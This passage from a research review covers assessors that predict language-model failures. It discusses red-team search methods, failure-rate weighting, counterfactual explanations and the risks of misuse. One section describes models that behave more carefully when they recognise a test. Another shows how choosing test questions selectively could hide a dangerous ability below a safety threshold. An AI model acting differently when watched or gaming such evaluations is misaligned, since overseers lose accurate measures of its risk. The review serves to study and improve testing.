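The first term favours questions that have often led to failures, and the second favours those the system has tried less often. Suppose β is 1 and N(u) is 20. A question with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 1.15, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 1.72, so the system explores the second further. The failure rate E(v)/N(v) serves as an assessor, but only for questions the search has already reached.

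Between 71% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions caused Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to fail, depending on the starting benchmark, compared with 38% to 67% for an earlier method, AutoDetect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, 36% to 46% of ProbeLLM's questions caused failures.

### When an assessor is worth its cost

Other searches can find a failure every two or three runs, so an assessor has to save money by lowering the cost of considering each candidate. In the screening example, finding 3,000 failures takes 7,750 runs of the target model with the assessor and 60,000 without it. But the assessor must also score all 100,000 prompts, so even if training it costs nothing, it saves money only if scoring a prompt costs less than about 52% of what it costs to run the target model on it.

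A small classifier easily meets that condition. ADeLe's GPT-4o ratings may not, unless each run of the target is expensive, as it would be for an agent that works for hours. ProbeLLM's tests cost up to about ten cents each, including writing the question and checking the answer, so when the target model is cheap, most of that money may go to steps other than running it.

Gathering training data may take little extra work. If the tester trains the assessor on 5,000 random runs, those runs also find about 250 failures, just as ordinary random testing would. But if the target model fails on one prompt in 10,000, the same 5,000 runs will probably find no failures for the assessor to learn from. Records from weaker models are most useful in this case.

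In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, finding a failure of the simulated car took a median of 2.7 hours with random testing and 1.1 minutes with the assessor, plus 5 minutes to train it. The assessor was still 27 times faster with training time included. For the humanoid, it was 61 times faster after 70 minutes of training. The gain grows with the number of failures the tester wants, because the assessor needs training only once per version of the target.

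Some predictors need hardly any training. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a few labelled examples in its prompt. They then used its predictions to choose test items for the 70-billion-parameter version on simple tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In one method, they gave priority to items where the large model seemed likely to disagree with the small model's estimate of the right answer. In another, they chose items the small model was uncertain about, so they didn't have to run the large model on every item. Both methods worked well, but a small model may be a poor guide to right answers on harder tasks.

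Checking possible failures can take more work than finding them. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), automatic judges flagged 312 possible failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19, so they had to look at about 16 cases for each real failure. If people mark every reply, an assessor also saves much of their time, because they mark 2.6 replies per failure in the screening example instead of 20. If an automatic judge marks the replies first, people spend their time mainly on its false alarms, and the assessor may do little to reduce those.

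### Finding different failures with realistic prompts

A search can find thousands of failures that all have the same cause. When Perez and colleagues trained their question writer hardest, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. An assessor is likely to cause the same problem. Broadwater and Broadwater found that similarity to known failures strongly predicts new ones, so the top-ranked prompts may mostly repeat failures the tester has already seen.

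Lee and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing the prompt with the highest value of

predicted offensiveness − λ × similarity to failures already found.

A larger λ makes the search give up some likely failures for more variety. The researchers measured similarity by shared sequences of words, so two differently worded prompts could count as varied even if they exposed the same fault.

Huang and colleagues instead group failures by both the question and the kind of mistake the model made. They suggest valuing a set of failures by

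U = Σ min(n_k, m),

where n_k is the number of failures in group k and m is the most that any group can contribute. With m set at 10, a set of 500 failures with one cause is worth 10, while 10 failures from each of 20 groups are worth 200. ProbeLLM doesn't maximise this value directly, but it did find varied failures. For DeepSeek-V3.2, its failures formed ten groups of about 11 each, while those from existing benchmarks formed four groups of about 30.

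Varied prompts are of little use if they are unlike anything the system will meet. Perez and colleagues required well-formed questions because users are unlikely to type the meaningless strings that some searches produce. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* searched only among starting conditions drawn from the agent's normal environment. In *AutoODD*, by contrast, the aircraft detector might fail on a scene because of how GPT-4o drew it, and a person would have to look at the image to tell.

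Majumdar and colleagues found faults in their edited photographs too. When the image editor changed the lighting, the shadows stayed where they were, and an object added to the scene could have different shapes in the two camera views. Predictions from real photographs were no more accurate than those from edited ones, although the researchers had only a fifth as many real photographs. Editing also can't show a change that wouldn't be visible in a photograph, such as a heavier object. Similarly, changing a prompt's wording won't reveal a failure that depends on the documents or tools a user has connected to the model.

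### Turning failures into a failure rate

The failures found by a targeted search don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. In the screening example, the model fails on 39% of the flagged prompts but only 5% of all prompts. Likewise, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 86% of the questions that ProbeLLM developed from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but that isn't its error rate on MMLU or for typical users.

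To estimate the ordinary failure rate, let f(x) be the model's chance of failing on prompt x, p(x) the probability of x in ordinary use, and q(x) the probability that the search chooses it. The failure rate in use is Σ p(x)f(x), while the search measures Σ q(x)f(x). The tester can correct for this by multiplying each result by p(x)/q(x), since

Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x) = Σ p(x)f(x).

Suppose all 100,000 prompts in the example are equally common, and the tester runs 1,000 random flagged prompts and 1,000 random unflagged ones. The model will fail on about 387 of the first group and 22 of the second, a raw failure rate of 20%. The weights are

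- for a flagged prompt, (1/100,000) / (0.5/7,750) = 0.155;
- for an unflagged prompt, (1/100,000) / (0.5/92,250) = 1.845.

The corrected failure rate is (387 × 0.155 + 22 × 1.845) / 2,000, or about 5%.

This correction works only if every prompt that could cause a failure has some chance of being selected. If the tester runs only flagged prompts, q(x) is zero for the rest, and no weight can account for the failures among them. The tester can then conclude only that the model fails on at least 3% of all prompts. Newly written prompts are also a problem, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to type them. A failure rate is therefore much easier to estimate with a pool of prompts recorded from real use.

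*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* proves that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). A prompt with a 1% chance of failure should therefore appear a tenth as often as an equally common prompt that always causes failure, not a hundredth. The tester doesn't know f(x) and has to use the assessor's prediction instead. If that prediction is far too low for some prompts, the search will rarely choose them, and the estimate will usually miss their failures. When it does include one, the failure's large weight will push the estimate far too high.

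With the assessor, 15,000 attempts were enough to estimate the simulated humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. Random testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. For finding a single failure, the assessor reduced the number of attempts by a factor of about 3,100. It can find a failure by recognising just one weakness, but must cover all the common ones to estimate the rate.

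Berrada and colleagues used similar weights for language models. With the same number of labelled items, their estimates typically had 32% less error than those from random testing. The method did badly in one case, which they traced to incorrect labels in the test data. A search for failures tends to pick out mislabelled items.

### Models that recognise a test

These weights correct for the choice of prompts, but they assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A language model might behave more carefully if something in the prompt suggests a test. Suppose it fails on 10% of certain requests when they come from real users but on only 2% when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of all tests. The tester will then measure a failure rate of 6%, however many prompts they run and however they weight the results.

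The assessor would learn the same misleading pattern. If the model behaves well on prompts that look like tests, the assessor will predict success for them, and the search will avoid them. The search could miss requests that the model would fail if they came from a real user. Heavy editing might make this worse by producing prompts that no user would write. The studies of simulated agents don't help here, because those agents were used only in the simulator.

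Testers can reduce the problem by starting from real requests and keeping the same instructions, tools and earlier conversation that the model would have in use. They can also measure it by taking real requests for which they have the model's original responses, running them again under test conditions, and comparing the failure rates. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 6% would require about 700 requests in each condition. Equal rates on ordinary requests wouldn't rule out a difference on the rare or dangerous ones, which are the hardest to collect from real use.

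## Counterfactual explanations of success and failure

Red-teamers look for where a target model fails. Once a failure is found, a counterfactual explanation shows what in the question caused it by giving a small edit that would have prevented it.

Searching for such edits with an assessor takes little compute. But the assessor may mispredict an edit's effect, and even an edit that does fix the answer may not show why the model failed.

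### The nearest input with a different outcome

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell treated this kind of explanation as an optimisation problem. Given an input x, a model's score f and a wanted score y, the search looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is small when the new input's score is close to y. The second measures the distance between the two inputs, such as the number of words that differ. Raising λ until the score is close enough to y gives the nearest input that reaches the target.

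Later work often writes the target as a condition. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define a counterfactual as the solution to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the model's answer. To explain a failure with an assessor, we replace the condition on the answer with one on the probability of success:

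minimise d(x, x′) subject to a(x′) ≥ t.

To explain a success, the condition becomes a(x′) < t.

A search for edits that change the model's answer can return ones that only swap one wrong answer for another. If the search instead requires a high predicted success, it finds edits after which the model is probably right, even if its answer stays the same.

### A word problem in both directions

Take the problem "Maya has 24 stickers. She gives 6 to Sam and buys 15 more. Five of Sam's stickers are torn. How many stickers does Maya have?" The answer is 33, but suppose the target model subtracts the five torn stickers and answers 28. The predictions in this table come from an invented assessor.

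| Edit | Predicted success | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 33 | 28 |
| Change 24 to 34 | 0.30 | 43 | 38 |
| Delete the sentence about torn stickers | 0.90 | 33 | 33 |
| Replace that sentence with "Then she throws five away" | 0.85 | 28 | 28 |

Changing 24 to 34 changes the model's answer, but the new answer is still wrong. Deleting the sentence about torn stickers leaves the correct answer at 33, and the model then answers correctly, which suggests that the irrelevant sentence misled it.

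Changing the problem so that Maya throws five stickers away also makes the model right, but only because the edit changes the correct answer to match the model's, while the model does the same sum as before. The edit hints at the mistake, since the model seems to have treated torn stickers as lost ones, but it doesn't correct the model's reasoning. A search for the cause of an error should therefore also require that the correct answer stay the same.

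The search can also go from success to failure. It starts from the version without the torn stickers, which the model answers correctly, and looks for the nearest edit that brings predicted success below 0.5. Adding the sentence about the torn stickers back lowers the prediction from 0.90 to 0.30. The correct answer is still 33, but the model answers 28, which confirms the failure.

Suppose replacing 24, 6 and 15 with 2,417, 689 and 1,536 lowers the prediction to 0.45. This edit changes three words, while the other edit adds six, so a search that ranks edits by the number of words changed would return it first. The correct answer is now 3,264, and if the model gives that answer, the assessor was wrong.

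### Images that raise a classifier's predicted competency

The closest study to this use of an assessor is *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025), which looks for edits to an image that would make a classifier more likely to be right, according to a separate competency score. The score multiplies the classifier's confidence in its answer by the estimated probability that the image resembles the training images. Unlike an assessor, the score requires the classifier's output.

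They used two classifiers, one for regions of a simulated lunar landscape and one for German speed-limit signs. For each classifier, they collected 600 images with low scores, 100 for each of six known causes: an unfamiliar object or sign, altered brightness, altered contrast, altered saturation, noise, and pixelation.

They compared five ways of editing the images. Two adjust the pixels directly, and the other three use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learned from familiar images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones in a more familiar form. The table gives the share of edited images with a high competency score and a measure of visible change, where 0 means no visible change.

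| Method | High score: lunar | High score: signs | Visible change: lunar | Visible change: signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust pixels, limiting visible change | 80.0% | 98.3% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adjust pixels, limiting change in the classifier's internal features | 81.3% | 95.8% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Rebuild the image | 88.7% | 74.7% | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Adjust the compressed image, then rebuild | 98.3% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.47 |
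| Rebuild the most similar familiar image | 99.5% | 91.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Adjusting pixels did best by the formula for the nearest counterfactual, because it raised the score with the least change. But these edits generally left the cause of the failure in place. An overexposed image stayed overexposed, and sometimes the edit was invisible. This looks like predictor exploitation. The autoencoder methods changed much more of the image and often corrected the fault, for example by removing noise or reducing the brightness.

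The autoencoder also turned unfamiliar signs for 20 km/h into signs with a familiar speed limit. Like the thrown-away stickers, this raises the predicted chance of success by changing the correct answer. Pohland and Tomlin's validity test couldn't detect this, because they counted an edit as valid if the competency score was high, whether or not the classifier then named the right sign.

They also tested whether the edited images helped an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model explain why the score was low, marking its explanations by hand. The model gave the true cause about 19% of the time on both sets without an edited image, but with one it was right for 35–37% of the lunar images and 29–31% of the signs. Most of the gain came from noise, where accuracy on the lunar images rose from 6% to at least 73%, while accuracy fell for pixelation.

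After fine-tuning on a few thousand images with explanations, the Llama model was right at least 98% of the time without edited images, and adding them made little difference. Counterfactuals may therefore be most useful when the explainer hasn't already learned the likely causes.

### Descriptions that make a model pick the right object

*Why Are You Wrong?* (Preintner, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) edits text instead. Its target models take two three-dimensional objects and a short description, and pick the object described. The researchers took 1,000 cases in which three models all picked the wrong object, and searched for a similar description that would make each model pick the right one.

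The search began with 20 descriptions that each had one word replaced. It then combined and altered the best ones over 30 rounds, trying 620 descriptions per case. It ran the target model on every description, so errors in an assessor's predictions could not affect the search. It found a working edit in 96.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the target model and the method of choosing new words. Random search was nearly as successful, at 94.5% to 99.1%.

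When a model chooses between only two objects, any edit to the description that changes a wrong answer makes it right, but the edited description may no longer be true of the object. In one version of the search, which could replace a word with any other of the same type, frequent swaps included "thick" for "thin" and "tall" for "short". Telling a model that a chair has thin legs may make it correctly pick the chair with thick legs, but this is bad advice for the person describing the chair because the description is false.

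The search was meant to keep each edited description close in meaning to the original by comparing their embeddings. With this method, the pairs had an average similarity of about 0.84 out of 1 for the strongest target model, yet GPT-4o-mini judged 71% of them dissimilar or very dissimilar in meaning. Even when a small language model suggested the replacement words, the best version still produced 50% to 61% dissimilar pairs. If a distance measure places opposites close together, a search that relies on it will return edits that reverse what the user meant.

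### Which words in a prompt matter

Language models write whole texts, so a search for counterfactuals must first define what counts as a changed outcome. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) lets the user supply a scoring function that compares the original and edited prompts and their replies. The method replaces one piece of the prompt at a time, runs the target model on each version, and continues from the highest-scoring version until the score passes a threshold.

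For 500 prompts on moral questions, they looked for edits that made Llama 2 chat models reply less helpfully, as judged by another model. They found such an edit for 88% to 97% of the prompts, after 9 to 28 runs on average.

Luss and colleagues also red-teamed a chatbot that answers questions about a company's conduct rules. The chatbot said no when asked whether someone with approval could consult for "a competitor" of the company, but yes when asked the same about a company that "is not part of" it. They judge the second answer incorrect, but the contradiction alone wouldn't show this, because different questions can have opposite correct answers.

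In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) run each prompt many times because language models' replies are random. A classifier checks each reply for a property such as toxicity, and the prompt's score is usually the share of replies that have it. An explanation is a set of words in the prompt such that replacing all of them with underscores brings the score below a threshold, but replacing only some of them does not.

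In one test, two open models wrote news articles from headlines. For a headline in which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenges Trump to a debate, each model wrote a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 runs. With the smaller model, OLMo 2, masking any one of the words "Trump", "Democrat", "accusation", "challenges" or "to" reduced the number of right-leaning articles to one or zero.

Together, the explanations predicted OLMo's behaviour on new headlines, even though some of these words look irrelevant. The researchers listed the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency, then picked the 100 unused headlines that contained the most words from the list. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles from these headlines 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines.

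Their toxicity test is closer to red-teaming. They ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each and found explanations for those that most often drew toxic replies. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new prompts, each containing five words drawn at random from either the offending prompts or the explanations.

| Prompts given to OLMo | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| Original 1,000 prompts | 0.6% |
| New prompts with words from offending prompts | 2.3% |
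| New prompts with words from explanations | 3.0% |

Words from explanations did slightly better than words from the prompts as a whole, but Goethals and colleagues report no significance test. If each of the 100 new prompts in a group counts as one observation, the 0.7-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily explain it. By the same calculation, the rise from 0.6% to 3.0% is only about 1.5 standard errors.

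None of these searches on text used an assessor, but one could reduce the number of runs needed by first narrowing the list of prompt versions to test. Masking each word of a 17-word prompt in turn, with 100 runs for each version and for the original, takes 1,800 runs. Masking every pair of words takes another 13,600.

### From a changed prediction to a cause

Suppose an assessor predicts failure on a question and success on an edited version. We can conclude that the edited feature caused the failure only if both predictions are right and the edit changed nothing else.

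If the failure has already happened, the main doubt is whether the target model would succeed on the edited version. Searches tend to pick out inputs that the assessor gets wrong, so the tester has to run the target model on the edited version more than once. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, an edit that has no effect will still appear to fix half of the failures when each is tested with a single run.

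Running each prompt many times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One prompt from Goethals and colleagues, about a call to fly the Confederate flag, drew 6 toxic replies from OLMo in 100 runs, just above their threshold of 5. If the true rate was 6% and masking a word had no effect, a new set of 100 runs would still fall below 5 about 28% of the time. With 17 words to try, several would appear to prevent the toxicity by chance.

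Replacing the five words in the published explanations with underscores brought the count down to 0 or 1, which is hard to explain by luck. But the five include ordinary words like "call" and "high" as well as "Confederate". Perhaps any gap in the sentence changes what OLMo writes, whichever word is removed. Replacing words with synonyms instead of underscores would help to show whether the word or the gap matters.

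*Would this change your answer?* gives an example of a more thorough test. While explaining a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min), Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. It actually returns values from 2 to 11. An investigating agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error, so it renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change the code's behaviour or the correct answer. The error fell from 26 of 30 runs to 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought the error back, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

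The sticker problem needs a similar check because deleting "Five of Sam's stickers are torn" removes a number and a distracting fact, and also shortens the question. Changing "Five" to "Some" removes only the number. If the model then answers 33, the number probably misled it.

Features that go together in the training data cause the same confusion in an assessor. Let L be a question's length and S its number of reasoning steps, on scales that make the two equal in every training example. Three formulas for the log-odds of success, 4 − 2L, 4 − 2S and 4 − L − S, then fit the data equally well. All of them give a question with L = S = 3 log-odds of −2, or a 12% chance of success. But if the assessor has learned 4 − 2L, shortening the question raises the predicted chance to 50%, whereas if it has learned 4 − 2S, removing a step does. More data of the same kind can't show which formula is right,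 so the tester has to run the target model on long questions with few steps and short questions with many.

Even a confirmed edit may be one of several that would change the behaviour. When a behaviour depends on a combination of words, removing any one of them stops it, which may be what happened with the five words in OLMo's headline. When either of two words is enough to cause the behaviour, stopping it requires removing both. For the same headline, one explanation of Llama 3.1's articles required masking "accusation" and "after" together. A search that reports only the nearest edit omits the alternatives, and a small difference in how it measures distance can change which edit the user sees.

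### Assessors that recommend a harder question

People expect success to be less likely on harder questions, but an assessor's predictions may not follow that pattern. Suppose an assessor gives these predictions for questions that differ only in how much knowledge they require.

| Knowledge demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

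A user has a question at level 3 and wants at least a 65% chance of a correct answer. Level 4 is the nearest level that offers this, so the explanation would be that the model failed because the question demanded too little knowledge.

The rise at level 4 could come from the training data. For instance, the level 4 questions might have been mostly multiple-choice, which would make them easier to guess. The rise could also be real, because a precise technical term can make a question require more knowledge but also make it easier for a language model to answer.

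One remedy is to forbid predictions that rise with demand. If levels 3 and 4 have the same number of training questions, the best fit under that rule gives both levels their average, 0.575. The nearest level with a 65% chance is then level 1, and the strange advice disappears. But if the rise was real, the assessor is now wrong about both levels. Before imposing the rule, a tester should run the target model on questions at levels 3 and 4 that share a format and a subject.

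### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a model. Luss and colleagues note that their formula covers such attacks too, and that methods for contrastive explanation also require the edited input to be realistic.

Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues, in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2022), identify conditions under which common methods for generating the two are equivalent. Freiesleben, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2022), argues that the true label distinguishes them, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be.

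With an assessor, an edit might fool either the assessor or the target model. If an edit raises the predicted chance of success but the target model still fails, the edit has fooled the assessor and explains nothing about the target. If the target reliably goes from wrong to right, we learn something about the target from the edit, even if the edit looks trivial. If adding a stray comma makes a model fail, the edited input is an adversarial example, and the comma is also the correct explanation of the failure. Requiring realistic edits is still useful, because users and developers can do little with an explanation that involves text nobody would type.

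### Whether explanations help predict the effect of an edit

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* tests this with claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. The researchers had already measured the effect of each edit. They kept a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once.

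Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims either alone or with one of three tools that describe a model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools than Opus had. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, an automatic judge found a stated causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An assessor that reads activations might likewise predict success well without showing which change to the question would matter.

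Training on the results of edits worked better. Two Qwen models trained to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour did much better on new claims than before training, and their AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. This suggests that assessors may also benefit from training on pairs of original and edited questions. The assessors described earlier learned mostly from collections of separate questions, which contain few examples of what a small edit does.

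The Qwen models trained to write explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because their explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A target model can also propose its own edits. Kalyvas and colleagues had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models classify a text, rewrite it as little as possible to change their classification, and classify the new version. The table shows how often the classification changed, averaged over three ways of prompting.

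| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | Llama 3 | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Llama 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. The largest models had around 70 billion parameters, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

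In one version of the prompt, the models first listed the words behind their classification and then changed only those. Their edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked in the texts, but didn't consistently change the classification more often. With the largest Llama model, the edits changed the classification for 89% of the reviews, compared with 96% when the model simply continued the conversation in which it had classified the review. People may therefore prefer explanations that describe the model's behaviour less accurately.

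These edits also show only what would change the model's answer. Turning a dull film into an engaging one changes the correct classification too, so the model may be right both times. A model that reliably makes such edits may not be able to find one that would correct a mistake. A tester could still have an assessor rank the model's suggested edits.

### Advising users how to rephrase a request

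A counterfactual explanation can serve as advice if it gives the user a wording that is more likely to work. For example, Preintner and colleagues found that their models tended to associate "small" with an object's width and "short" with its height. To describe the shorter of two objects, "short" is therefore more likely to work than "small".

Goethals and colleagues tested rewording on a larger scale. In the 100 headlines that contained the most words from their list, they replaced those words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit". The share of right-leaning articles fell from 49.8% to 31.4%, a lower share than for random headlines.

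Another of their tests shows how easy it is to overrate such advice. Their story prompts started with an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences that their explanations had identified lowered the score to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, which is about three-quarters of the same improvement. The comparison is slightly biased against the explanations, because almost a third of the random sentences also appeared in them.

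Neither test measured whether answers became correct. To measure this, a tester could take 200 questions that the target model got wrong and ask each again in three ways: unchanged, randomly reworded, and in the wording that the assessor rates most likely to succeed. Suppose the model then gets 40, 50 and 70 right, respectively. The assessor's wording appears to fix 35% of the failures, but repeating the original question fixes 20% and random rewording fixes 25%, so using the assessor to choose the wording adds only 10 percentage points.

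The advice must also preserve what the user is asking for. Users can remove irrelevant details, split ten sums into separate requests or state the format they want and still ask for the same thing, but lowering the demand for knowledge or reasoning usually changes the request. An assessor doesn't distinguish between these kinds of change, so an unrestricted search may recommend an easier question that the user doesn't care about. For example, it may suggest asking for the capital of France instead of a summary of French tax law, because that would greatly raise the predicted chance of success.

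If a system can find a better wording without changing the request, it can often use that wording itself instead of suggesting it to the user. Advice is more useful when a developer will use a prompt thousands of times, since they can test the new wording on questions with known answers before adopting it. It is also useful when only the user has the missing information, because no search over wordings can supply it. For example, if someone asks for the time of the next train to Newport, an assessor might predict failure because several towns have that name, and the system can then ask which one the user means.

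## Misuse, over-reliance and outdated predictors

An assessor that helps a developer find a model's unsafe replies can also help an attacker find them. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise this objection to their own work in PredictaBoard. They answer that safety researchers can deal with the weaknesses before deployment, so predicting harmful inputs probably reduces risk overall. They offer no data to support this answer.

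Their answer holds only if defenders find the failures first, can repair them, and get the repairs to users before attackers act. Software security offers the best evidence on all three conditions, because its researchers regularly have to decide what to do with the flaws they find.

### Whether defenders find failures first

Before release, only the developer can run the target model, which gives it a clear advantage. Working with a software maker can give defenders a similar advantage. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity.

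After release, anyone who can query the model can record its failures and train an assessor on them. Different people also tend to find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck noticed that some of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects already had fixes. It also noticed that another group had found and fixed one of them, in the encryption software OpenSSL, well before Anthropic's report. If two groups of defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker may find it too.

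Not everyone who finds a flaw warns the people who could fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* describes a pseudonymous researcher who published more than 30 working demonstrations of flaws in open-source software without telling the maintainers. The researcher claimed to have used AI to automate the search. An analyst told the magazine that attackers were already using the most severe of the flaws.

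### Whether repairs work and arrive in time

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing software flaws often helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is harder to defend against because it often exploits social habits. For example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by telephone, exploiting a trust in familiar voices that no software patch can remove.

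The failures an assessor predicts are closer to software flaws, because they are faults in the target model itself. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, an update reaches every user at once, but copies of an open model that people have already downloaded don't change. Repairs are also less certain than software patches, because further training can change the model's answers to many other inputs. The developer could instead block every prompt the assessor flags. In the earlier screening example, this would prevent 3,000 failures but also block 4,750 prompts that the model would have handled well.

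Even when repairs are possible, finding flaws can be much faster than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
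| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws, and Anthropic notes that users may not have installed those patches. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. Many reports now go to maintainers without that review, so maintainers have to do it themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, analysed 34 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

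These totals leave out some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Anthropic's model on their own software, and that outsiders can't count the flaws these companies quietly fix. The delay has led to few known attacks so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that credit Anthropic, and reported that attackers were known to have used only two of them.

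Fixing a failure takes longer when several developers' models share it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they require different information and don't share reports by default. Someone who finds a failure in five companies' models may have to file five different reports. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many recipients. An inverted assessor could still overwhelm those recipients with reports, so testers should confirm failures and group similar ones before reporting them, although this leaves the failures unfixed for longer.

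### Publishing an assessor or restricting it

A developer can use an assessor to find failures without giving it to anyone else. So even if PredictaBoard's argument about defenders using assessors is right, publishing assessors could still do more harm than good.

Suppose attackers find a share u of a model's failures, and defenders repair a share r in time. If the two are independent, attackers can use a share

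u(1 − r)

of the failures. Say that without publication u is 10% and r is 40%, which leaves 6% of the failures open to attack. Publishing the assessor raises u to 30%, but outside researchers help with repairs, so r rises to 70%. Attackers can now use 9%. Publication reduces the risk only if defenders repair more than 80% of the failures.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because attackers and defenders with the same assessor tend to find the same failures. If the developer publishes the assessor only after fixing everything it flags, attackers gain little from searching with it.

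The best argument for publication is that secrecy may protect very little, because capable attackers can build their own assessors. Secrecy also leaves users without a warning about which answers to distrust and prevents outside researchers from checking the developer's claims. Longpre and colleagues note that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a model in ways the developers never considered.

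In response to this kind of argument, Shevlane and Dafoe say we should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. Publication most helps people who can use a tool but couldn't have built it. A published assessor would also let them screen prompts privately, so the developer couldn't notice the attempts.

Shevlane and Dafoe give a related reason for not releasing detectors, which is that anyone who has a detector can use it to select what it misses. For example, researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a system to detect them. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of them.

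Publishing an assessor seems easier to justify if it predicts ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to school mathematics, because users benefit from the warnings and attackers gain little. If it predicts dangerous replies, there seems to be a stronger case for restricting access, at least until the developer has fixed the failures. The developer could share such an assessor with vetted testers and publish only its accuracy, but fewer people would then look for the assessor's mistakes, and someone would have to decide whom to trust. A website that offered predictions would also need to limit queries, because a user who could make enough of them could search for inputs on which the model is predicted to fail.

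### Choosing test questions that flatter a model

Someone could also use an assessor to make a model look better or safer than it is, by selecting the questions with the highest predicted success, running the model on them, and reporting the score as if the questions were typical. No published study appears to document this use of assessors, so the risk is inferred from what assessors can do and from other kinds of selective reporting.

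The same method could hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a safety policy requires extra precautions if a model succeeds on more than 20% of a set of 1,000 hazardous tasks. A well-calibrated assessor gives the model a 10% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 50% chance on the rest, so its expected score is 30%. A tester who picks 80 tasks from the harder half and 20 from the easier half can expect a score of

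0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

The model then appears to be below the threshold, though every reported result is true.

Selective reporting can make a useless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrated this with a method that classified sequences of measurements after discarding the first quarter of each. It appeared to beat the standard method on 20 selected datasets, but not on the whole archive. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that the choice of datasets can also seriously distort comparisons between forecasting models.

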